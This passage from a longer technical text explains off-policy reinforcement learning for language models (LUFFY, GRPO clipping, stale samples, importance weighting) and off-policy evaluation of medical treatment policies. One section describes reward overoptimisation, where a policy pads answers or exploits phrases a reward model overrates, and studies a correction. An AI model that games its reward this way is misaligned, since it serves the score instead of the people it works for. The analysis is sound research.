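*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that mixes demonstrations into reinforcement learning. LUFFY modifies GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. LUFFY puts one trace from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, in a group with seven of the learner's own answers. If all seven are wrong, the average reward is 1/8, so the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875. If four are right, its advantage is 0.375, and if all seven are right, it is zero. The demonstration therefore has the most influence on questions the learner can't yet answer, where it would learn nothing from a group of only its own wrong answers.

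The demonstrated tokens should then carry importance ratios, but Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1 for every token. This lets them use existing datasets and avoids the mismatch between the two models' tokenizers. The ratio then equals the learner's own probability, $\pi$, so unlikely tokens are barely reinforced. In their tests, training reinforced the tokens that were already likely, the model's answers quickly became less varied, and its early lead over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared.

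LUFFY's remedy, *policy shaping*, replaces $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also settled on 0.1 in its reproduction of LUFFY, after trying 0.01 and 0.2. The table gives the gradient with respect to a demonstrated token's logit, before it is multiplied by the advantage.

| Learner's probability | Copying | Weight of π | LUFFY with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
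| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

Shaping makes the gradient for a token with probability 0.001 ten times as large, but still only a hundredth of the gradient from copying the demonstration. LUFFY learns most from tokens that the model gives a probability of about 8%.

Other researchers think that copying pushes unlikely tokens too hard. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with a reward only for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and an implicit weight of $1/\pi$, so a token with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000. *GFT* (2026) uses the same derivation and calls the result a degenerate case with high variance. To correct the weighting, *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by its probability.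 This gives the "weight of π" column that Yan and colleagues were trying to avoid. The paper reports better results than ordinary fine-tuning on several difficult benchmarks.

The two sides disagree about whether an unlikely token is usually a reasoning step the model has yet to learn or a quirk of the demonstrator's wording that the model should ignore. The token's probability alone isn't enough to tell which it is.

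Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.2 for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. A year later, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced the weak fine-tuning baseline to software bugs. To save memory, training programs split each batch into pieces and add up the gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library, passed on the gradient from only the first piece. A second, less harmful bug gave too much weight to tokens in pieces with few tokens. LUFFY's training didn't use DeepSpeed, so the main bug lowered only the fine-tuning scores.

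| Method | Mathematics, Qwen | Other subjects, Qwen | Mathematics, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, as first reported | 50.1 | 57.8 | – |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| Corrected fine-tuning | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |

The Llama column uses five of the six mathematics benchmarks. In mathematics, the single LUFFY rerun on Qwen scored below the published result, but corrected fine-tuning beat the published result too. On other subjects, fine-tuning alone scored lower than LUFFY and moved ahead only after reinforcement learning. A shorter version with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning scored 55.6 in mathematics and used a little over half of LUFFY's computation.

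The gap is widest on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with little mathematical training. After fine-tuning, it earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of reinforcement learning, while with LUFFY it never reached 30%. The weak training signal on unlikely tokens probably explains part of this, since a model with little training in a subject will assign low probability to more of the demonstrator's tokens. The later reinforcement learning also shortened the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers, which had become long in imitation of DeepSeek-R1, from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700.

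These results come from two fairly small models trained on mathematics. Limozin and colleagues also note that LUFFY and similar methods are meant to replace the separate fine-tuning stage, so none of the papers tested mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning on a model that had already been properly fine-tuned on them. That combination might do better than either method alone.

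## Reusing samples when training language models

Reinforcement learning for a language model is usually somewhat off-policy, even though the model learns only from its own answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a checking program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The model's weights have usually changed between writing an answer and training on it. Even when they haven't, the software that generates the answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

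### How the data become off-policy

Producing answers takes a lot of compute, so engineers usually collect a large batch and make several updates from it. For example, in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collect eight answers to each of 256 mathematics questions and split them into four updates of 64 questions each. By the fourth update, the model has changed three times since it produced the answers.

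Answers also become outdated because they take different amounts of time to write. Some run to thousands of tokens, and a system that waits for the longest answer in each batch leaves much of its hardware idle. Asynchronous systems therefore continue writing answers while the trainer updates the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the lag that builds up during writing from the lag that builds up in the queue afterwards. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first 400 tokens of an answer, version 12 writes the other 600, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. The tokens are then 3.8 versions old on average, with 0.8 of this lag from writing and 3 from the queue.

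Discarding the stalest answers would shift training towards easy questions, because long answers span more model versions and tend to come from harder questions. Li, Ling and colleagues built a filter, PACE, that discards answers only when finished ones pile up. It is less likely to discard a long answer if newer weights still give its early tokens similar probabilities. On mathematics questions, PACE raised average accuracy by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same time, and it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. In a separate test on the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, they allowed answers up to $k$ updates old. Early learning slowed as $k$ rose, most clearly at $k=8$.

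Even in synchronous training with one update per batch, the probabilities used to sample an answer differ from those the trainer computes. Most systems write answers with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with a separate trainer. The two round numbers differently, and engineers often store the engine's weights at lower precision to save time. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a gap in log-probability of about 0.02 per token with an 8-bit engine, or about 2% in probability. Over a long answer, the gaps added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,000 in the answer's probability.

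Some mismatches are logging errors. If the engine draws only from the most likely tokens but reports probabilities from the full distribution, the importance ratios have the wrong denominator, as with the licensing filter in the music app. If the trainer converts the finished text back into tokens, it may get a different sequence from the one the engine drew. Li, Zhou and Lan recommend fixing both errors in the software, because weighting formulas can't be expected to correct them.

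### Policy lag and numerical discrepancy

The remaining mismatch splits exactly into two parts. Let $b$ be the probability that the engine gave a token when it drew it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the trainer computes for it with the *same* weights, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability under the trainer's current weights. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{b}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{b}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

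For example, if the three probabilities are $b=0.20$, $\pi_{\text{old}}=0.21$ and $\pi_\theta=0.30$, the full ratio of 1.5 is the product of 1.43 from policy lag and 1.05 from numerical discrepancy. To separate these two factors, the trainer has to process every answer again with the old weights. In Li, Zhou and Lan's system, this took 54 seconds of a 113-second training step, although they attribute 19 of those seconds to an unnecessary calculation.

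The split is useful because the parts behave differently. In their runs, the discrepancy stayed about the same size throughout training, while the lag grew by two orders of magnitude. The lag also increases itself, because it biases an update, and the biased update moves the model further from the one that wrote the answers.

### The two jobs of the ratio in PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and its variant GRPO train on each token $y_t$ of an answer by maximising

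$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. PPO estimates the advantage $A_t$ with a second network. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

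The gradient for one token is

$$\mathbf 1_{\text{clip}}\cdot\rho_t\cdot A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and Zhang and colleagues use this form to separate the ratio's two jobs. As a multiplier, $\rho_t$ corrects for the change in policy, just as it does in the importance-weighted policy gradient. Through the indicator $\mathbf 1_{\text{clip}}$, which is either 1 or 0, it limits how far the policy can move. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the two together give these weights:

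| Advantage | Ratio | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Negative | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 |

Clipping stops an update only if the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the update would push it. The update still raises the probability of a token from a good answer that has become half as likely. If a token from a bad answer has become ten times as likely, the update pushes its probability down with a weight of 10, so some implementations add another limit for that case.

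### Token ratios and sequence ratios

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the exact importance weight for an answer is the product of its token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO avoid multiplying the ratios by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This introduces the same kind of bias as in the street-and-park example, because a token's ratio corrects for the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not for how often the model would have written that text.

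*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting error in the gradient by a multiple of $e^{D}-1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios in the answer. For the 1,000 tokens, $D$ is about 10 and the factor is again about 21,000, so the bound guarantees very little on long answers unless the policies are extremely close. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If half the ratios were 1.01 and half were 1/1.01, the exact weight would be 1, but the factor would still be about 21,000.

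Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Chujie Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the example this is 1.01 instead of 21,000. It is no longer an importance weight, and multiplying by it doesn't make the average gradient correct. It is better understood as a measure of how far the model has moved on this answer, which GSPO uses to decide whether to clip. The clipping interval has to be much narrower than PPO's. A 1,000-token answer would have to become about $10^{79}$ times as likely before its GSPO ratio reached 1.2.

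Li, Li and colleagues propose another way to control the ratios. Their method accepts each token at random with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio available at that point. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1 and rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratio. This changes the gradient estimate on average, although the researchers write that it doesn't. In the music app, where the ratio is 0.25 for song A and 4 for song B, the method accepts every play of B, so B's weight falls from 4 to 1. The average weight on A is 0.30. The estimated value of the new policy is then 0.64 minutes instead of the true 1.8. The error arises because the rejected records are no longer a fair sample of the old policy, so the ordinary ratio is the wrong weight for them. The method pulls weights towards 1, which adds bias but lowers variance. That may still help training, and the researchers report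 gains with several algorithms.

### Truncated importance sampling

Truncated importance sampling uses capped importance weights to correct for the mismatch between engine and trainer. Each token gets the weight $\min(\pi_\theta/b,\,C)$, where $b$ is the probability the engine reported. Li, Zhou and Lan use $C=2$. Truncation differs from clipping. If a token has a ratio of 5 and a positive advantage, full weighting counts it 5 times, truncation at $C=2$ counts it twice, and clipping gives it no weight.

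Suppose the model chooses between two words. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, the engine gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and both lead to answers with an advantage of +1. Neither word is better, so the average update should be zero. Without weights, the average update to the first word's logit is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the model drifts towards the engine's rounding errors. If both advantages are −1, it drifts away from the engine, which widens the mismatch. Weighting each word's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, 0.83 for the first word and 1.25 for the second, cancels the drift exactly. Capping the ratios brings some of the drift back for rare tokens whose ratio exceeds the cap.

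In 2026, Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin proposed *score centring*, which subtracts the average push directly, so it doesn't need a ratio. It removes the drift in the example whatever the advantage is, but when some words are better than others, it still averages their effects using the engine's probabilities.

### What happens when the samples get old

Li, Zhou and Lan tested these corrections on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. Training lasted 40 steps, each using eight answers to each of 64 puzzles. In one set of runs, the engine had up-to-date weights stored in 8 bits, while in another it kept the initial weights for all 40 steps, so the data became staler with every update. The table gives percentage accuracy on new puzzles, averaged over three runs for the smaller models and from a single run for the 8B model.

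| Method | 0.6B, 8-bit engine | 0.6B, frozen engine | 1.7B, frozen engine | 8B, frozen engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 8.2 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| On-policy training | 46.5 | 46.5 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| No correction | 26.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.0 |
| PPO | 26.2 | 0.0 | – | 20.7 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 51.4 |
| Their combined method, DLC | – | 31.7 | 51.9 | 49.6 |

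Score centring fully repaired the damage from the 8-bit engine but did badly on the small models when the engine was frozen. Importance weighting did better than centring on the 0.6B model but failed badly on the 1.7B model. The researchers trace that failure to the effective sample size of the token ratios, which fell below half the batch at step 11. The model began to diverge from the on-policy runs at the same step, and by step 30 the difference was 152 times the usual difference between two on-policy runs. A few very large ratios made the effective sample size fall below half the batch sooner. If the log-ratios had followed a normal distribution with the same average, this would have happened at step 14, so someone who tracked only the average lag would have noticed too late.

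DLC clips the lag ratio, centres the numerical discrepancy and copies the current weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. On the 1.7B model, it copied the weights only once in each run. Without the copying, two of the three runs ended below their starting accuracy, yet the models still looked normal on text that the frozen engine had written. The damage was in tokens the engine rarely produced, so the samples used for importance weighting seldom showed it.

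The threshold of one half is a reasonable warning sign, but the evidence that it marks a real boundary comes from a few runs of one model. Adding the same refresh rule to truncated importance sampling raised its accuracy on the 1.7B model from 0.5% to 36.6%, but one of the three runs still collapsed. On the 8B model, truncated importance sampling without any refresh came within about four points of on-policy training and slightly outperformed DLC.

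#### Removing one job at a time

Zhang and colleagues also used Countdown, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and two updates per batch. When they removed the ratio as a multiplier but still used it for clipping, GRPO trained almost as well as the full method over 300 steps. Training became unstable when they kept the multiplier but removed clipping. Three variants of GRPO also didn't need the multiplier. One of these, Dr. GRPO, didn't need clipping either, with a final reward of 0.73 without it and 0.74 with it.

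Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so its updates are smaller than GRPO's. If one answer in a group of eight is right, that answer has an advantage of 0.875 in Dr. GRPO and 2.65 in GRPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the need for a limit grows with the size of the updates.

Most surprisingly, GRPO with just one update per batch collapsed within 800 steps. The data always came from the current model, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping never took effect. They propose a limit that doesn't use ratios, which is to skip any answer whose tokens have an average probability above about 0.86 under the current model. Changing a probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the policy by at least about $\delta^2/\bigl(2p(1-p)\bigr)$ in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For the same $\delta$, this minimum is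 about 25 times as large at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$. The method remained stable with one update per batch and cut the time for an epoch from 3.37 to 2.85 hours, because it doesn't need the old probabilities. It was also stable with 16 updates per batch, where it ended with a reward of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each batch of 256 answers supplied 32 consecutive updates of eight answers each, so the last answers were about 32 updates old when used. On-policy training reached 52.6% accuracy. Two runs with GRPO's clipped ratio reached 53.8% and 52.1%, and two with GSPO reached 52.3% and 53.1%. Ignoring the staleness lowered accuracy to 48.1% and 49.1%. Using the ratio without clipping was no better than ignoring the staleness, with accuracies of 48.0% and 46.3%.

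### Whether the experiments conflict

Clipping was harmless and effective in Hou's stale runs, while PPO fell to zero on Li, Zhou and Lan's smallest model. Both clipped a probability ratio, but the denominators differed. Hou divided by the probability under the model that wrote the answer, so the clip limited the total change since then. Li, Zhou and Lan's PPO runs divided by the probability under the trainer just before each batch, so the limit reset every time. A token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten batches, or about 6.2 in total, without triggering the clip. DLC, which clips relative to the model that wrote the answers, did much better on the same frozen data.

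Zhang and colleagues' finding that the correction can be dropped is also compatible with the severe damage that uncorrected training did under a frozen engine. In their experiment, the ratio is exactly 1 for every token in the first of the two updates, and the second comes after one small step, so the multiplier has very little to correct. Their uncorrected version also kept the clip, while Li, Zhou and Lan's had neither the multiplier nor the clip. Zhang and colleagues expect the correction to matter more as data get older. Hou's experiment can't settle this because it has no run with clipping but without the multiplier.

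The number of updates is a poor measure of staleness. When Li, Zhou and Lan halved the learning rate, the model took about twice as many steps to move the same distance. Thirty-two small updates may therefore leave the data fresher than eleven large ones. The three experiments used different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes, so Hou's result with 32 steps doesn't contradict a failure at step 11.

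The on-policy collapse in one study is also compatible with the healthy on-policy runs in the other two, which were much shorter. Hou's longest run had 200 steps and Li, Zhou and Lan's had 40, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw the collapse late in an 800-step run. Together, the results support keeping some limit on the size of updates even when the data are fresh, measuring the ratio against the model that actually wrote the answer, and generating new answers when the effective sample size drops. All three studies used models with at most eight billion parameters and arithmetic or mathematics problems that a program can mark, so larger models and longer tasks may behave differently.

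### Getting more from old answers

Hard clipping wastes more data as the data age, because more tokens fall outside the interval and contribute nothing. *GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "utilization collapse". Its method multiplies each ratio by a bell-shaped factor, $\exp\bigl(-\tfrac12(\log\rho/\sigma)^2\bigr)$, that shrinks gradually as the ratio moves away from 1. With $\sigma=1$, a ratio of 2 gives a weight of 1.6 and a ratio of 10 gives 0.7, so extreme samples still count a little. The paper tests the method on control and robot tasks, including one with a 7B model that takes images and instructions, but not on written answers.

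M2PO removes only the most extreme tokens in a batch, until the average squared log-ratio of the rest is small. In *Prosperity before Collapse* (2025), Haizhong Zheng, Jiawei Zhao and Beidi Chen report that it matched on-policy training with data at least 256 updates old. It did much worse in Li, Zhou and Lan's comparison, where the 8B model ended with zero accuracy under the frozen engine. Even with a maximum lag of four updates, the 1.7B model reached only 23.8%, compared with 52.9% for truncated importance sampling. These results suggest that M2PO's ability to tolerate data 256 updates old depends heavily on the training setup, but they don't refute the original result, because they come from single runs by researchers who had a rival method and used a different optimiser.

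*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives good answers full weight in the training update and weights each bad answer by its importance ratio, capped at 1. Once a bad answer is a tenth as likely as when the model wrote it, it gets a tenth of the full weight. This is meant to keep training from lowering the probability of bad answers indefinitely.

Replay buffers let training reuse answers, but an answer that looked informative when it was stored may not stay so for long. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) multiply each stored priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the age in updates. With $\tau=10$, the priority halves about every seven updates. They base the exponential on a proof that the effective sample size of $n$ records is at most $n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, and on a rough assumption that the KL divergence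 grows in proportion to age.

On models of 0.5B to 7B parameters, the reported relative gains over on-policy training were 46% on a search task and 367% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Ordinary prioritised replay made results worse. Relative gains can look very large when the starting score is low, but the contrast between the two kinds of replay is informative. Oddly, the design also raises the usual prioritised-replay weights to full strength during training. They then cancel the preference for fresh data on average, because the learner rarely draws old records but gives them a large weight when it does.

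### Reweighting the reward model's data

In the cases so far, the reward for an answer stayed correct however old the answer was. When a reward model supplies the scores, its training data also go stale. People usually compare pairs of answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those pairs. The scores may keep rising while people like the answers less, a failure called *overoptimisation*.

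Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama treat this as an off-policy problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They periodically retrain the reward model on the same human judgements, using importance weights that favour answers the current policy is more likely to write, then continue reinforcement learning with the retrained model. The method needs no new answers or labels.

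Suppose a very simple reward model can learn only that longer answers are better or that they are worse. In 90% of the labelled pairs, both answers are short and people prefer the longer one. In the other 10%, both are long and people prefer the shorter one. The reward model learns that longer is better, so the policy starts writing long answers. Once 90% of the pairs sampled from the policy would be long, importance weighting gives the long pairs in the data a weight of 9 and the short pairs a weight of 1/9. The long pairs now make up 90% of the total weight, so the retrained reward model learns that longer is worse, which stops the policy from padding its answers. However, the uneven weights reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 labelled pairs to about 120.

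Reweighting helps here because the reward model is too simple to fit both kinds of pair. It would help less if the model could learn separate rules for short and long answers, just as the delivery robot's conflict disappeared once it could set a separate speed for each place. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they still fit some pairs at the expense of others, and reweighting can make them more accurate on the answers the policy now produces.

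Ackermann and colleagues report that their correction made the reward model more accurate and led to better final policies than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot data. This is evidence that reweighting reduces overoptimisation, but there are two reasons to doubt that it can prevent the problem. First, the weight of a pair includes the sequence ratios of both answers. For two 1,000-token answers with token ratios of 1.01, the exact weight would be about 440 million, so the method can't use exact weights on long answers once the policy has changed a lot. Second, if the policy starts producing a high-scoring phrase that appears in none of the labelled answers, there is no judgement to give more weight to. People would have to label some of the policy's new answers, which is the expense the method was designed to avoid.

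## Deciding whether a learned policy may be deployed

A high estimated value is a weak reason to deploy a policy, because the estimate may depend on a few records or on a cause that nobody recorded. Much of the best evidence about catching such errors comes from medicine, where hospitals keep detailed records, a bad treatment policy can kill people, and researchers have checked one another's estimates on the same database of intensive-care patients.

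The table lists seven checks, roughly from least to most demanding. The first five need only the log and the two policies' probabilities, expert review takes specialists' time, and a trial exposes real people to the new policy.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Actions the new policy would take that the log lacks | Unrecorded differences between the people who received each action |
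| Effective sample size | An estimate that depends on few records | Missing actions |
| Largest weight | One dominant record, or a badly wrong behaviour model | Missing actions |
| Agreement between unlike estimators | Errors that affect only one of them | Errors they share |
| Sensitivity to hidden confounders | How strong an unrecorded cause must be to cancel the gain | Whether such a cause exists |
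| Expert review | Recommendations that make no sense to a specialist | Plausible recommendations that do harm |
| Limited trial | Frequent harms, and how people use the advice | Rare harms and small changes in outcome |

### How withholding treatment can score well

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the log contains many bad outcomes with treatment and hardly any outcomes without it, which leads the learner to overrate minimal treatment.

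Weighted evaluation can make the same mistake. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 100 are critically ill. Doctors treat half the mildly ill patients, but 2% of this group die whether or not they are treated. Doctors treat every critically ill patient and 40% die, but 90% would die without treatment. Overall mortality is 5.8% under the doctors and would be 10.8% if nobody received treatment.

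For a policy that never treats anyone, each of the 450 untreated mild patients has a weight of 2 and everyone else has a weight of 0. The self-normalised estimate of mortality is therefore 2%, so the deadly policy looks much better than the doctors. The effective sample size of 450 and the maximum weight of 2 both look acceptable. Only the average weight, 0.9 instead of 1, shows that a tenth of the patients are missing from the estimate.

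Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy they tested, including the doctors'. Only patients who had received neither drug kept any weight in the estimate for that policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

Their learned policy had a similar problem. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatment it recommended throughout their stay, so the rest had zero weight. The matched patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. These counts are upper limits on the effective sample size, because the non-zero weights may be unequal.

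### The AI Clinician dispute

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned sepsis treatment from the same database. It sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Weighted importance sampling estimated a higher value for its policy than for the doctors'.

In a 2019 critique, Russell Jeter and colleagues reported that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of their runs. They argued that whatever raised that policy's score might also have raised the AI Clinician's. They also objected that four-hour steps are too long for patients whose blood pressure can fall quickly.

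The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients, but argued that this could not explain their own result because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor on average than doctors do. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had built a separate model and used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

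The reply is right that the critique was not a replication, but its answer on selection is weaker. Importance weighting keeps the patients whose treatment matched the policy being evaluated, and those patients can be unusual whatever the policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, found only 25 matching patients for a policy that also used 750 states.

Two other pieces of evidence in the reply are weaker than they seem. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. This rules out some highly unusual recommendations, but an action with a 5% probability has an importance ratio of 20, and the ratios from each step are multiplied together. The developers also simulated 2.5 million patient stays with their model and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The simulation followed the doctors' policy, so it tests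 the model where data are plentiful, not where the AI Clinician departs from normal practice.

The 2018 article also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of evidence and found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so the recommendations of a policy that mostly favors low doses will tend to match the doctors' choices for patients who survive.

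The learned policy can also depend on arbitrary choices about the data. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. At most one of these policies can be the best, so engineers should compare reruns before asking specialists to review any.

Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept and wrote that it needed prospective testing before clinical use.

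### The stroke registry

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Rhee used Conservative Q-Learning to train a policy that chose among six drug regimens, mostly combinations of drugs that prevent clots, soon after the stroke and again at discharge. Rhee then evaluated the policy with *fitted Q-evaluation*, a direct method that fits a separate Q-function for the finished policy.

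The policy appeared to improve on the doctors by 0.0069. When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration to the reward, the gain rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. The smallest clinically important difference on this scale is about 0.167, so even the larger gain was 6% of that. A reader who looked only at the p-value could have taken the result as strong evidence for the new policy.

Importance weighting could not confirm the gain. The 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, or 0.21% of the actual number, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. With only two decisions, a weight that large means the behaviour model assigned that patient's actual treatment a probability of at most about one in 10¹⁵. Such an unlikely event should not appear in a registry this size, so the model was almost certainly wrong about that patient.

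The average weight would have shown that the problem went beyond one patient. If both figures describe the same set of weights, the average must be at least 200 billion, when it should be 1. An effective sample size of 93.6 makes the weights look better than they are, because the formula measures how evenly the weight is spread and doesn't show whether the total is correct.

Rhee traced the apparent gain to the reward, which depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke. Patients with severe strokes receive different drugs and end up more disabled, so the effect of severity can appear in the value estimate as an effect of treatment. Rhee trained a model to predict disability from information available before treatment, then based the reward on how much better or worse each patient did than predicted. The gain fell to 0.0033. After a similar adjustment to the deterioration penalty,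 it was 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.29. In a second test, which used disability after one year, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004.

This confounding came from severity, which was in the records. In theory, subtracting the predicted disability should not change the comparison between policies, because each patient's prediction is the same under both. But the gain shrank, which suggests that the fitted Q-function had not properly separated the effect of severity from that of treatment. The adjusted reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, so severity may not account for the whole change. Either way, the gain is too fragile to justify changing anyone's treatment.

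### When two estimators agree

Agreement between estimators is useful evidence if they fail for different reasons. Importance sampling fails when the weights are uneven, and fitted Q-evaluation fails when the value model is wrong. The critic used to train the policy is a poor independent check, because the policy was chosen to score well on it. In the stroke study, estimates taken directly from such critics were between 5 and 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

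*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows how agreement between estimates can mislead. In the system it describes, a language model trained to imitate doctors proposes eight treatments and a separate critic picks one. On 500 held-out patients, a weighted doubly robust estimate put the policy's value 0.214 above that of the doctors' treatment, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the policy.

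| | Stroke registry | Sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 44,894 | 500 |
| Effective sample size | 93.6 | 1.9 |
| As a share of patients | 0.21% | 0.4% |
| Largest weight | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ | 333 times the average |
| Apparent gain | 0.0101 | 0.214 |
| After a further test | 0.0025 | 0.058 at a second hospital |

The two studies measure gains on different scales, so only the weight figures are comparable. In the sepsis study, one patient carried about two thirds of the total weight, and Pei and colleagues had to cap 47% of the importance ratios. The doubly robust estimate uses the weights to correct the predictions of fitted Q-evaluation. With an effective sample size of 1.9, the correction adds very little independent information, so the two estimates will tend to share errors.

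The narrow interval doesn't solve this problem. Pei and colleagues computed it by repeatedly resampling the same 500 patients while holding the fitted models fixed, so it doesn't account for errors in the models or for kinds of patient missing from the sample.

The size of the estimated gain is also doubtful. Survival counts as +1 and death as −1, with a discount of 0.99 per step. By a rough calculation for stays of average length, the new policy's estimated value of 0.881 would mean that mortality fell from 15% to about 2%. That would be an extraordinary improvement from adjusting two treatments.

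At the second hospital, Pei and colleagues blended the policy with the doctors' choices until, on validation patients, the effective sample size was at least 10% and no patient accounted for more than 10% of the weight. The estimated gain was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This better-supported estimate is consistent with no improvement, but it does not prove that the first gain was false, because the hospitals and policies differ.

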